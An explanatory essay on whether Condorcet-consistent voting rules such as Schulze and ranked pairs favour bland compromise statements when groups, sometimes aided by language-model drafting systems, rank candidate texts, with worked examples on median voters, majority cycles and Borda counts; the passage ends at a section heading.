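# Do Condorcet voting rules favour bland compromise statements?

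## What does it mean to choose a group's statement by ranking?

A group that needs to issue a joint statement, such as a residents' association answering a council consultation or a citizens' assembly writing up its advice, often has several candidate wordings and must choose one. One way to choose is for every member to rank the candidates from best to worst and for the group to apply a voting rule, a fixed procedure for picking a winner from the rankings. Some of these rules go back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher. Condorcet rules share the principle that an option able to beat every other option head to head should win. Critics suspect that these rules reward compromise wordings that say very little.

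In some recent systems a language model, the generator, reads each member's views and drafts the candidate statements. The members then rank the drafts, or a second model predicts how each member would rank them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine, which uses both methods in turn. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where software agents interview their users, then write and rank candidates on their behalf.

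### From rankings to pairs

A ranking carries more information than a single vote. A member who ranks three statements also reveals which she prefers in each of the three pairs they form. For this reason, Condorcet argued in 1785 that elections should ask voters to rank all the candidates, in a passage Barnett translates in *The French Connection*. The number of pairs grows quickly (three options form 3 pairs, four form 6, sixteen form 120), but each member still submits only one ranking, and whoever counts the ballots works out every pairwise preference from those rankings.

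The pairwise margin between two options is the number of voters who rank the first above the second minus the number who rank them the other way. An option with a positive margin against every rival is the Condorcet winner, whether it wins each pair by one vote or by a landslide. Barnett notes that Condorcet used the totals only to see which option won each pair and then discarded them.

Suppose nine residents have to tell the council what they think about traffic in the town centre. The candidate statements are "Charge cars £10" (T), "Charge cars £5" (M) and "Don't charge cars" (N).

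| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | T (£10) | M (£5) | N (no charge) |
| 4 | N (no charge) | M (£5) | T (£10) |
| 1 | M (£5) | T (£10) | N (no charge) |

M beats T by 5 votes to 4, because the four residents who want no charge and the one who wants £5 prefer M. M also beats N by 5 to 4, because the four who want £10 and the one who wants £5 prefer M. M is therefore the Condorcet winner, even though eight of the nine residents would rather have sent something else. The argument for electing M anyway is that if the association sent T or N, five of its nine members could object that they preferred M.

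Other ways of counting the same ballots give different results. On first choices alone, T and N tie with four each, and M has one. Instant runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. It would remove M and transfer its ballot to T, the £10 charge, which would then win by 5 to 4.

Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist who argue for Condorcet voting in American elections, use a larger example with the same pattern. Red has 45 per cent of first choices, Blue 30 and Purple 25. Everyone who prefers Red or Blue ranks Purple second, so Purple beats Red with 55 per cent and Blue with 70. Purple wins with the fewest first choices. Foley and Maskin count this in the rule's favour because they think Purple bridges the divide between two extremes.

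But a Condorcet winner doesn't have to be a compromise. If five of the nine residents had ranked T, the £10 charge, first, it would have beaten each of the other two statements however the other four residents ranked them.

### When majorities run in a circle

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Condorcet gave an example with 60 voters in which A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. This is called a majority cycle. It can happen even when each voter's own ranking is consistent, because a different set of voters makes up each majority.

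The traffic vote would produce a cycle if three residents ranked the statements T, M, N, three ranked them M, N, T and three ranked them N, T, M. T would beat M, M would beat N and N would beat T, each by 6 to 3. Residents with the ranking N, T, M might think that a £5 charge annoys drivers without reducing traffic, so the town should either charge enough to reduce it or not charge at all.

A usable rule has to name a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Brandt, Dong and Peters, in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, define a "Condorcet extension", also called a Condorcet-consistent rule, as a voting rule that returns the candidate who beats every other in pairwise majority comparisons whenever there is one. The definition leaves open what to do in a cycle, and the rules differ there. The Schulze rule, which both the Habermas Machine and Habermolt use, compares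 chains of pairwise wins, while ranked pairs accepts wins from the largest down. When a Condorcet winner exists, all of these rules elect it, so a complaint about what Condorcet winners are like applies to all of them.

Cycles are rare in public elections. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-ballot elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first choices. All but two of these elections had a Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin caution that none of them used a Condorcet-consistent rule, and that the rule in force can affect who decides to stand. A city's voters choosing among politicians are also in a very different situation from nine neighbours choosing among texts.

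### Three meanings of "bland"

People first made this complaint about politicians, not statements. In *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, written for FairVote, an American group that campaigns for instant runoff voting, Slatky (2010) imagines a strong liberal and a strong conservative with 40 to 50 per cent of the vote each, and a moderate with 10 to 15. The moderate is everyone else's second choice, and so is the Condorcet winner unless one of the other two has an outright majority. The traffic vote has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Slatky calls such winners centrist by nature, says that voters may merely dislike them less than their rivals, and warns against falling back on the least common denominator. These are three separate complaints, and one can apply to a statement without the others.

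A statement is centrist if its position on the matter in dispute is in the middle of what the group's members want. M is centrist because its proposed charge is £5, between the £10 and £0 proposed in the rival statements. In a group whose members wanted £10, £15 and £20, the centrist position would be a £15 charge, even though few drivers would call that moderate.

A least common denominator is a text that rules out hardly anything. M does not fit that description, because it rules out free entry and a £10 charge, and even £4 and £6. By contrast, all nine residents could sign "traffic in the town centre should be managed fairly", which is compatible with every proposed charge. The scoring rubric in *Agora* (2026), a project for teaching people to find consensus, reflects this difference. Assessors are to judge a statement's quality independently of its popular support, and the rubric includes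 "the wage should be fair" as an example of an ambiguous sentence that may win high support and still deserve a low score.

Low and colleagues use a five-point scale for actionability, which is close to commitment. A pure principle scores 1, a direction without specifics 2, a concrete recipe that still lacks some detail 3, a commitment that names who must act and on what terms 4, and a drafted policy 5. The sentence about fairness would score 1. M would probably score 3, since it fixes the price but leaves out the hours, the boundary and who collects the money. T would score the same, although it stands at one end of the dispute and M in the middle. A statement can also be both extreme and vague, such as "drivers should pay a really substantial charge".

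A statement is disliked less if fewer voters rank it low. Nobody ranks M last, while four residents rank T last and five rank N last. These rankings reflect the voters' preferences and don't measure how much content M has. They don't even show that anyone likes M. Slatky has a point here, because a resident who ranks M second may find it quite acceptable or almost as bad as the statement she ranks third.

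A statement that wins every pair can also be ranked low by many people. If five residents put the £10 charge first and four put it last, it wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Schulze rule for this reason in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They regard the rule as inherently majoritarian because it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, and they cite its Condorcet consistency as evidence. Their objection is nearly the opposite of the claim that Condorcet rules favour bland compromises.

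Even when no candidate has an outright majority, the Condorcet winner can differ from the least objectionable option, the one that fewest voters put at or near the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But ten voters place C third, while only five place B third and nobody places B last, so B is the least objectionable. The Borda count, which gives points by place in each ranking and is not Condorcet-consistent, elects B with 44 points to C's 38.

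A statement is bland only if few people object to it and the reason is that it commits the group to little. Few people object to M, but that is because the residents who want £10 prefer M to no charge, and the residents who want no charge prefer M to £10.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry about Condorcet-consistent rules is that they select vague statements. The argument is that the winner sits at the median of the group's opinion, the point with half the members on either side, and that the wording at the median is vague. Each step of this argument needs its own test.

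The claim about the median rests on a 1948 theorem by the economist Duncan Black, which holds when members' preferences fit a certain pattern along a single scale. Charges in pounds form such a scale, but statements that also differ in reasons, tone or length may not, so the question is whether real groups' rankings fit the pattern.

Black's theorem identifies the winner's position on the scale but not how much the winner rules out, so we can't infer from it whether median wordings are vague. M is a counterexample to the claim that they always are, but a made-up vote among nine people can't establish what median wordings are usually like. That would require scoring real statements separately for position and commitment.

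Getting from those two claims to the conclusion requires a comparison between rules. If the winners are vague, the rule is at fault only if a different rule, applied to the same candidates and rankings, would have picked something more definite. If every candidate was vague, the vagueness came from the people or the generator that wrote them. Tessler and colleagues fear "short, bland statements" if their procedure expands to very large groups, but they attribute this risk to optimising for endorsement. Low and colleagues attribute generic language to the demand that one text feel close to everybody. A voting rule unrelated to Condorcet could create either pressure.

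## Why does a Condorcet winner sit at the median of opinion?

Black's theorem applies to groups whose members disagree along a single scale, such as the size of a traffic charge. If every member likes a proposal less the further it lies from the charge she wants, the middle member's favourite proposal beats every other one head to head. The proof depends on several assumptions about how people rank proposals.

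### Single-peaked preferences

A voter has single-peaked preferences if she has one favourite point on a scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose ideal income tax rate is 20 per cent. It would be surprising if his second choice were 70 per cent and his third 40. A graph of how much he liked each rate would then fall from 20 to 40 and rise again at 70, so his preferences would not be single-peaked.

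A voter's preferences need not be symmetric around her peak. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, points out that the condition only determines how she ranks options on the same side of her peak. A resident who wants a £5 charge must prefer £6 to £10 and £4 to £1, but she can rank £10 above £4 if she thinks low charges are useless.

All nine ballots in the first traffic vote are single-peaked. The second traffic vote, which produced a majority cycle, included three residents who ranked no charge first, £10 second and £5 last. Their ballots dip in the middle. Putting the three statements in a different order wouldn't make every ballot single-peaked. As Elkind and colleagues note, if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same scale, only the two options at its ends can be anyone's last choice. In the second vote, each of the three statements came last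 on somebody's ballot.

According to Vlek's *Duncan Black* (2009), a set of lecture slides on Black's 1948 paper, Black expected preferences to be single-peaked in votes on numerical quantities, such as the school-leaving age.

### The proof

The members of an odd-sized group can be lined up by their favourite candidate statement, with those who favour the lowest charge on the left. Let C be the middle member's favourite.

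In a vote between C and a higher charge, the middle member votes for C. Everyone to her left has C or a lower charge as their favourite. Going up the scale from that favourite, they reach C before the higher charge, so they prefer C too. Together with the middle member they are more than half of the group, so C wins however the members to her right vote. Against a lower charge, C wins with the votes of the middle member and everyone to her right.

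In the first traffic vote, the middle member is the fifth of nine, the resident who wants £5, so her favourite won both of its pairwise comparisons.

The same assumptions rule out majority cycles. In a cycle among three options, the option in the middle of the scale loses to one of the outer options, which loses to the other outer option. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter, so someone must rank the middle option last. Nobody with single-peaked preferences does that. The Schulze rule and ranked pairs differ only when there is a cycle, so they elect the same statement when Black's conditions hold and the number of voters is odd.

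### What the theorem assumes

Voters can disagree about which statement is best, but they must all see the statements in the same order on one scale. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) describes single-peaked preferences as likely when voters care mainly about position, and less likely when they also care about something else, such as how amicable a candidate seems. If voters also care about a statement's tone, their preferences might likewise not be single-peaked on the scale of charges.

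The theorem also assumes sincere voting. Black assumed that each member "votes in accordance with his valuation", in a passage that Vlek quotes. This is a fairly weak assumption, because a voter can't gain by misstating her best point on the scale. Elkind and colleagues explain that if a member to the left of the middle pretends to want an even lower charge, the middle stays where it is. If she pretends to want a higher one, she either changes nothing or moves the result further from what she wants.

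False rankings that don't fit the scale can do more damage. Suppose one of the four residents who want £10 ranks no charge second and £5 last, hoping to defeat the compromise. No charge then beats £5 by 5 to 4, while £5 still beats £10 by 5 to 4 and £10 still beats no charge by 5 to 4. Her insincere ballot has created a cycle, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. She may get her £10 charge or no charge.

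Finally, the proof needs complete rankings. Suppose the eight residents at the two ends of the traffic vote mark only their first choices, and the options they leave blank count as tied for last place. The £10 charge now beats £5 by 4 to 1 and no charge by 5 to 4, so it is the Condorcet winner. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the ballots no longer record the second preferences that made the £5 charge win. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, warn that single-peakedness no longer guarantees majorities free of cycles when rankings are incomplete. The problem matters in public elections, where many voters rank only one or two candidates. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, found in simulations that such ballots make Condorcet winners less moderate on average. The problem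 should matter less when a small group ranks a handful of statements and the system requires a full ranking.

### The winner has to be on the list

Suppose five committee members want charges of £1, £2, £3, £9 and £10, so the median is £3. If the only candidate statements propose £9 and £10, the £9 statement wins by 4 to 1, although three members want to charge £3 or less. The theorem still holds, because the £9 statement is the median voter's favourite of the two. The result is poor, but no voting rule could have done much better with those two statements.

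Black left this problem aside, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). Aldrich (2023), a political scientist, adds the assumption that anyone can propose anything at any time. Somebody will then eventually propose the median voter's ideal, if only the median voter herself, and it will defeat the current proposal. A group that ranks a fixed list of statements can choose one near the median only if whoever wrote the list included one.

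When no statement matches the median exactly, the nearest one doesn't always win. Miller shows that it wins if every voter judges options purely by their distance from her own best point. It can lose if some voters would rather miss their best point on one side than on the other. Suppose the committee must choose between £2 and £5, and the member who wants £3 would rather charge too much than too little. She votes for £5 along with the two members who want £9 and £10, and £5 wins by 3 to 2, though £2 is closer to the median of £3.

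### A median is not an average

A Condorcet winner sits at the median of opinion, but people often mistake it for a compromise that splits the difference between the two sides. In the committee example, the median of £1, £2, £3, £9 and £10 is £3, while the mean is £5 and the halfway point between the lowest and the highest is £5.50.

Now suppose the committee chooses between statements proposing £3 and £6, and each member votes for the one closer to the amount they want. The members who want £1, £2 and £3 vote for £3, and those who want £9 and £10 vote for £6. The £3 statement wins by 3 to 2. It would beat a statement at the mean or at the halfway point by the same score.

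The difference grows if somebody takes a more extreme view. If the member who wants £10 decides she wants £100, the mean rises from £5 to £23 while the median stays at £3. Miller concludes more generally that voters other than the median voter can move, join or leave without changing the result, as long as the median stays where it is. A minority can't pull the winner towards itself by wanting something more extreme.

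The English statistician Galton (1907) made much the same case for the median four decades before Black. The median of 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox in a weight-judging competition was 1,207 lb. Galton said it expressed the voice of the people, since a majority would condemn any other estimate as too low or too high. The ox yielded 1,198 lb, which was closer to the mean of the guesses, 1,197 lb, which Galton gave in a letter three weeks later. But his argument was about what a majority would accept, not about accuracy, and he recommended the median to juries setting damages and councils setting grants. He objected that an average gives "cranks" voting power in proportion to their crankiness, a remark Karl Pearson quotes in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography of Galton.

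An average also rewards exaggeration. If the committee took the mean of its members' requests, the member who wants £10 could get exactly that by asking for £35. Under the median rule, asking for £35 instead of £10 would not change the result.

However, a rule can resist exaggeration without choosing a result in the middle. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a theorem about a family of median rules that the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. Each rule takes the median of the voters' own best points and a set of fixed points, which number one fewer than the voters. Moulin showed that these are the only rules on a single scale that treat voters alike, never choose an option when everyone prefers another, and never reward voters for misstating their best point. If half of the fixed points are at each end of the scale, the result is the ordinary median, and if they are all at the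 top, it is the highest charge that any voter wants. A group could therefore choose a rule that favours higher charges and is just as hard to manipulate, but it would have to accept that a majority might prefer a lower charge.

### Uneven and even splits

Three members of the committee want low charges and two want high ones. The Condorcet winner, £3, is the charge favoured by a member of the larger camp. The same is true whenever one camp has more than half of the members, because the middle member then belongs to it.

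The larger the majority camp, the further inside it the winner lies. Suppose 80 of a group's 99 members are in the low-charge camp. The median member is the 50th from the low end, so 30 members of her own camp are closer to the other side than she is. If the low-charge camp has only 51 members, just one of them is closer to the other side, so the winner comes from the camp's moderate edge.

The median falls between the two camps only if neither has a majority, so the members in the middle must outnumber the difference in size between the camps. Suppose there are again 99 members, with nine in the middle. If the camps have 48 and 42 members, the difference is six and the median is one of the nine. If they have 50 and 40, the difference is ten and the median is in the larger camp. The first traffic vote is an extreme case, since the camps are equal and one resident in the middle decides the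 result.

A group with an even number of members can also split exactly in half with nobody in between. Suppose four members want charges of £1, £2, £9 and £10. Elkind and colleagues' version of the theorem implies that every charge from £2 to £9 is unbeaten, and if each member prefers whichever charge is closer to their own choice, any two charges in that range tie. The theorem doesn't determine whether the group ends up with £2, £5.50 or £9. According to Vlek, the chair would have to decide in Black's committee. In an automated system, the tie-breaking procedure would determine the result.

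The complaint about compromise is strongest when opinion splits almost evenly, because a winner between the two camps may be the first choice of very few people. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) raises doubt about whether voters would often tolerate a winner with the fewest first-choice votes. A nine-member residents' association might have similar trouble explaining an official view that eight members ranked second.

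It is hard to say how common such splits are, partly because the number of camps depends on how researchers place people on the scale. McCune and colleagues re-examined a model that placed American voters by the strength of their party identification, which produced two camps in most states. When they instead placed voters by how they described themselves, from very liberal to very conservative, they found three camps, one of them in the middle.

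The theorem therefore gives less support to the worry about bland statements than people tend to assume. It predicts a median winner if the group's rankings meet Black's conditions and somebody has written a statement at the median. In an uneven split, the median position belongs to the larger camp, which doesn't need to soften it to win over the other side. This fits the objection from Chooi and colleagues that Condorcet-consistent rules favour majorities too much.

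A median position does not determine how a statement is worded. "Charge £3 on weekdays between 7am and 7pm" and "charge something like £3, with details to follow" are at the same point on the scale, and Black's proof does not determine which of them the residents would prefer.

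## Does the median result hold when statements differ in several ways?

Black's theorem assumes a single scale, but two statements about a traffic charge can differ in the amount they propose, the hours when it applies, the reasons they give, their tone and their level of detail. Theorists treat each difference as a separate dimension, so that a statement is a point in a space and each voter has a favourite point there. They usually assume, for simplicity, that a voter prefers whichever of two statements is closer to her favourite point.

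The median result still holds if everybody agrees about the extra dimensions. Suppose nine residents want different charges but all want the same polite tone. Their favourite points lie on a straight line, and the median resident's favourite still beats every other statement, including rude ones that propose the same charge. The result can fail when people disagree about two things at once and their favourite points don't lie on a single line.

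### How much symmetry a winner needs

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out the condition for one point to beat all others in two dimensions. According to Merrill, Grofman and Feld, his condition for an odd number of voters is that one voter's favourite is at that point and the other voters can be paired so that the two favourites in each pair lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it.

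Suppose one of five residents wants to charge £5 for 8 hours a day. Two others also want 8 hours, but one wants to charge £3 and the other £9. The last two also want to charge £5, but one wants 4 hours and the other 10. The statement "£5 for 8 hours" beats every alternative, because any change to it displeases the first resident and at least one from each pair, which makes a majority of at least three.

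Suppose the resident who wants £5 for 10 hours changes her preference to £6 for 10 hours. If everyone cares as much about £1 as about an hour, a charge of £5.30 for 7 hours and 54 minutes now beats the old winner, £5 for 8 hours, by 3 votes to 2. This small change leaves the group with no Condorcet winner among all possible statements, although hardly anyone would propose the statement that defeats the old winner.

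In 1972, Davis, DeGroot and Hinich expressed the same requirement in terms of lines. A median line has no more than half of the voters on either side of it. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) restates the theorem that a point beats all others only if it is some voter's favourite and every line through it is a median line. If a majority lay on one side of some line through the point, they would all prefer another point a small step in their direction.

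Real groups will rarely be so symmetrical. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that in several dimensions, even modest differences in taste violate the known conditions for avoiding cycles, including single-peakedness.

### Three residents at the corners of a triangle

An example with three residents shows the problem. Ana wants to charge £4 for 4 hours, Ben £10 for 4 hours and Cleo £4 for 12 hours. Their favourites form a triangle on a chart of pounds against hours. The table shows how far four candidate statements are from each resident's favourite, again counting £1 as one hour.

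| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 for 4 hours | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| £4 for 5 hours | 1.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| £7 for 8 hours | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| £6 for 6 hours | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

Ana and Cleo prefer £4 for 5 hours to £6 for 4 hours. Ben and Cleo prefer £7 for 8 hours to £4 for 5 hours. Ana and Ben prefer £6 for 4 hours to £7 for 8 hours, so these three statements form a majority cycle. The remaining statement, £6 for 6 hours, loses to £6 for 4 hours but beats the other two.

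Adding better candidates wouldn't help, because every possible statement loses to some other. No point lies on all three lines joining pairs of residents' favourites, so any statement lies off at least one of them. Moving the statement straight towards that line brings it closer to both favourites on the line, so those two residents prefer the new statement and outvote the third.

The residents could vote on the charge and the hours separately. The median charge is £4 and the median time is 4 hours, so Ana would get everything she wants, even though Ben and Cleo both prefer £7 for 8 hours. Miller notes that an outcome reached issue by issue can lose to a proposal that changes two issues at once, and that the outcome can also depend on how the group divides up the issues.

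More dimensions also allow larger majorities to be dissatisfied. Miller cites a theorem by Joseph Greenberg which implies that in two dimensions, some point always exists that no rival beats with more than two-thirds of the votes. This threshold rises to three-quarters in three dimensions and four-fifths in four.

### What the chaos theorems imply

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when no statement beats all others, majority cycles generally extend over the whole space of possible statements. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any statement to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

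Miller explains that without Plott's symmetry, every statement loses to some statement further from the centre of opinion. Someone who controls the order of votes can therefore propose a series of winning changes, each further out than the last. Eventually the group reaches a statement so remote that the original would beat it, which closes the cycle.

People often confuse McKelvey's result with a theorem that Norman Schofield published in 1978. McKelvey's route depends on jumps from one side of the space to another. Schofield considered gradual paths, and Miller says that in two dimensions these paths stay essentially within the region where any change would make somebody worse off.

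These theorems show that a median statement isn't guaranteed to win, but they don't imply that any statement could win a ranked vote. McKelvey's agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences, can invent new options, and puts them to the vote one pair at a time, with the loser dropping out. When a group ranks a fixed list, the count compares every pair at once, and a cycle can leave the group without a winner only if all the statements in the cycle are on the list.

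In the triangle example, leaving "£6 for 4 hours" off the list makes "£6 for 6 hours" the Condorcet winner, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The agenda-setter's power has passed to whoever writes the candidate statements, who may not know they are using it.

### The pull towards the centre

Voting theorists have since found that majority preferences are still a good deal ordered even when they run in cycles. One measure of this order is the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is a kind of median in two dimensions, and its radius measures how far the voters are from Plott's symmetry. If the symmetry is perfect, the radius is zero and a majority always prefers whichever statement is closer to the centre.

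With three voters, the yolk is the circle that fits exactly inside their triangle. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, its centre is at £6 for 6 hours and its radius is 2. Grofman and Feld prove that one statement beats another if it is closer to the centre by more than two radii, which is 4 units here. The centre itself therefore beats any statement more than 4 units away, such as £10 for 10 hours.

Each vote can move the outcome outward by at most 4 units, so McKelvey's agenda-setter would need at least five votes to take these three residents from the centre to a statement 20 units away. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area, because moving a group inward is much easier than moving it outward.

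The uncovered set is another way to find the options with a serious claim to win. One statement covers another if it beats that statement and everything that statement beats. The uncovered set contains every statement that no other statement covers. In the table, £7 for 8 hours beats only £4 for 5 hours. £6 for 6 hours beats both, so it covers £7 for 8 hours. The other three statements are uncovered.

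The covered statement is the one equally far from all three residents. Being equally far from everyone doesn't stop a majority from preferring a statement closer to its own members. But some Condorcet-consistent rules don't exclude covered statements. All the pairwise wins here are by 2 to 1, and the Schulze rule would leave all four statements tied.

If every possible point is an option, the uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the centre, and in Miller's computer calculations its boundary is usually 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre. McKelvey (1986) showed in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* that the uncovered set contains the outcomes expected under three institutions, including competition between two candidates and cooperation in small committees. The choice of institution may therefore matter less than his earlier theorem suggested.

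The strength of this pull depends on the group. In simulations that Miller reviews, the yolk shrinks as voters are added, and with several hundred its radius is about a quarter of what it is in most small groups. A residents' association of nine therefore can't rely on having a small yolk. Polarisation enlarges the yolk. In Miller's example of two clusters of 218 and 217 voters, the yolk lies against the inner edge of the larger cluster, and moving one voter to the other cluster would shift it to the other side. A narrow split on a single scale has a similar effect.

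### How often do cycles occur?

The largest body of evidence on cycles comes from elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys to study 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into 424,413 individual rankings, treating equal ratings as ties, and compared every pair of options in each election.

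None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also counted cycles further down the order and found five among 8,099 sets of three options.

A survey could miss a cycle by chance, so Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples produced a cycle. Ties can also hide cycles, so they broke the ties by adding small random amounts to the ratings, again 10,000 times per election. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5 per cent of these runs.

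A study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis seems to disagree, since it found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of cases. But in every election it found at least one party that could count as a weak winner, meaning it lost to no other. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a party clearly beat its rivals than about cycles.

Cycles were rare even though voters' preferences had several dimensions. A statistical analysis of the ratings found three underlying dimensions in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. Evidently, people can disagree about several things without producing a cycle when they choose from a short list.

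Barbaro and Kurella attribute the result mainly to ideology. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left-right scale, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. Among three leading parties in the Dutch election of 2017, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked the centrist party D66 last, and about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences. This did not meet Black's condition, but it was enough to prevent a cycle.

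### From parties to texts

Rankings of statements may lack this structure. Foley and Maskin also observe that voters' preferences in partisan elections largely line up from left to right, and parties spend years teaching voters where each party stands. Someone ranking several paragraphs that all recommend a charge of about £5 has no such guide. One resident may care about the opening sentence, another about an exemption for carers, and a third may hardly notice a difference.

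The yolk is also less useful for comparing similar texts. It determines the winner of a pair only when one statement is further from the yolk's centre than the other by more than twice the yolk's radius. Parties often differ by that much, but drafts written to express the same group's common view may differ by much less, particularly in a small group with a large yolk.

If people can barely tell the drafts apart, their rankings may also be partly random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when people rank a language model's responses independently and entirely at random, a cycle somewhere in the results becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are more orderly, and there can still be a Condorcet winner if the cycle is among the lower places. Still, adding more near-identical drafts creates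 more chances for a cycle.

In a January 2025 draft of their paper, Barbaro and Kurella remarked that studies of non-political elections, such as votes for the head of an academic association, find cycles more often than studies of political elections do, which is a reason for some caution. They suggested that ideology might explain the difference.

We can't infer from either kind of election how often cycles occur among candidate statements. To measure that, researchers would have to take groups' own rankings of statements and count how often no statement beats all the others, counting ties separately. They would also need to record how similar the statements were, because the consequences of a cycle depend on that. If every statement in a cycle proposes a charge of about £5, the method for resolving the cycle will hardly affect the charge, but it could determine whether the winning text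 specifies any hours.

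## How do Schulze, ranked pairs and Borda treat the least objectionable option?

The pairwise margins determine the winner under the Schulze rule, ranked pairs and Borda, and none of the three counts how many voters put an option last. The least objectionable option can therefore win or lose under any of them. The main difference is that only Borda can elect it over a Condorcet winner.

### A vague statement that only Borda elects

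Suppose five residents rank three candidate statements: "Charge cars £10", "Manage traffic fairly" and "Don't charge cars".

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £10 charge | Manage fairly | No charge |
| 2 | Manage fairly | No charge | £10 charge |

With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The £10 charge gets 6 points from its three first places. The option of no charge gets 2. The vague statement "Manage traffic fairly", which nobody ranks last, gets 4 points from its first places and 3 from its second places, so it wins with 7.

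The £10 charge is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the other statements by 3 to 2. Ranked pairs accepts wins from the largest down, starting with the 5 to 0 win of "Manage traffic fairly" over no charge. It then accepts both wins of the £10 charge, because neither closes a cycle, so the £10 charge ranks first. The £10 charge also wins under the Schulze rule, because a chain of pairwise wins leads from it to each other statement, and no chain leads back to a statement that nothing beats.

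The same reasoning applies whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs skips a win only if accepted wins already form a chain from the loser back to the winner. It never skips a Condorcet winner's wins, because such a chain would have to end with a win over the Condorcet winner, and there are none. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that a Condorcet winner is always the only Schulze winner. An option that ties with some rivals and loses to none is always a Schulze winner, though it may share the win.

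Borda gives a different result because it counts the size of each win. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across all its pairwise comparisons (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2018, *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*). The £10 charge receives 3 votes against each rival, for a total of 6. "Manage traffic fairly" receives 2 votes against the £10 charge and 5 against no charge, for a total of 7. Its unanimous win over no charge outweighs its narrow loss to the £10 charge. Without the "no charge" statement, the £10 charge would win under Borda too, by 3 points to 2.

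Barnett notes that Jean-Charles de Borda, a French contemporary of Condorcet, called his method an "election by order of merit". The result here has some merit, since two residents avoid the statement they like least and the other three get their second choice. But the group ends up making no specific request, although three of the five wanted it to ask for a £10 charge.

With these ballots, the Condorcet-consistent rules pick the definite statement and Borda picks the vague one, which is the reverse of the usual worry. But Borda scores depend only on how people rank the statements. If the residents had put "Charge £5 on weekdays from 7am to 7pm" in the vague statement's places on their ballots, it would have won by the same 7 points to 6. Borda therefore helps vague statements only if people tend to rank them second.

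### A cycle that divides the two Condorcet rules

When no option beats all the others, the Schulze rule and ranked pairs can disagree. Suppose thirty residents rank four drafts, A, B, C and D, with the following results.

| Pairwise win | Margin | What ranked pairs does |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12 | Accepts it |
| B over D | 10 | Accepts it |
| D over A | 8 | Skips it, because A already leads to D through B |
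| C over D | 6 | Accepts it |
| A over C | 4 | Accepts it |
| B over C | 2 | Accepts it |

The accepted wins put the drafts in the order A, B, C, D, so ranked pairs elects A. Draft A loses to D, but ranked pairs ignores that defeat because it contradicts two larger wins.

The Schulze rule also uses indirect comparisons. C loses to A directly, but C beats D and D beats A, so a chain of wins leads from C to A. The strength of a chain is the smallest margin of victory in it. For each pair of drafts, the rule compares the strongest chain in one direction with the strongest chain in the other.

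| Pair | Strongest chain from C | Strength | Strongest chain to C | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | C, D, A | 6 | A, C | 4 |
| C and B | C, D, A, B | 6 | B, D, A, C | 4 |
| C and D | C, D | 6 | D, A, C | 4 |

C has the stronger chain against every rival because its defeats are small, so the Schulze rule elects C. Every chain to C must end with a win over C, and the largest such win is A's, by 4, so no chain to C can be stronger than 4. The other three drafts have larger worst defeats: 8 for A, 10 for D and 12 for B.

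To find the Borda winner, we add up each draft's margins, counting wins as positive and defeats as negative. A's total is 12 − 8 + 4 = 8, B and C each total zero, and D totals −8. Borda therefore elects A, as ranked pairs does. On the usual scale of three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, A has 49 points, B and C have 45 each, and D has 41.

### A mild defeat is not the same as few last places

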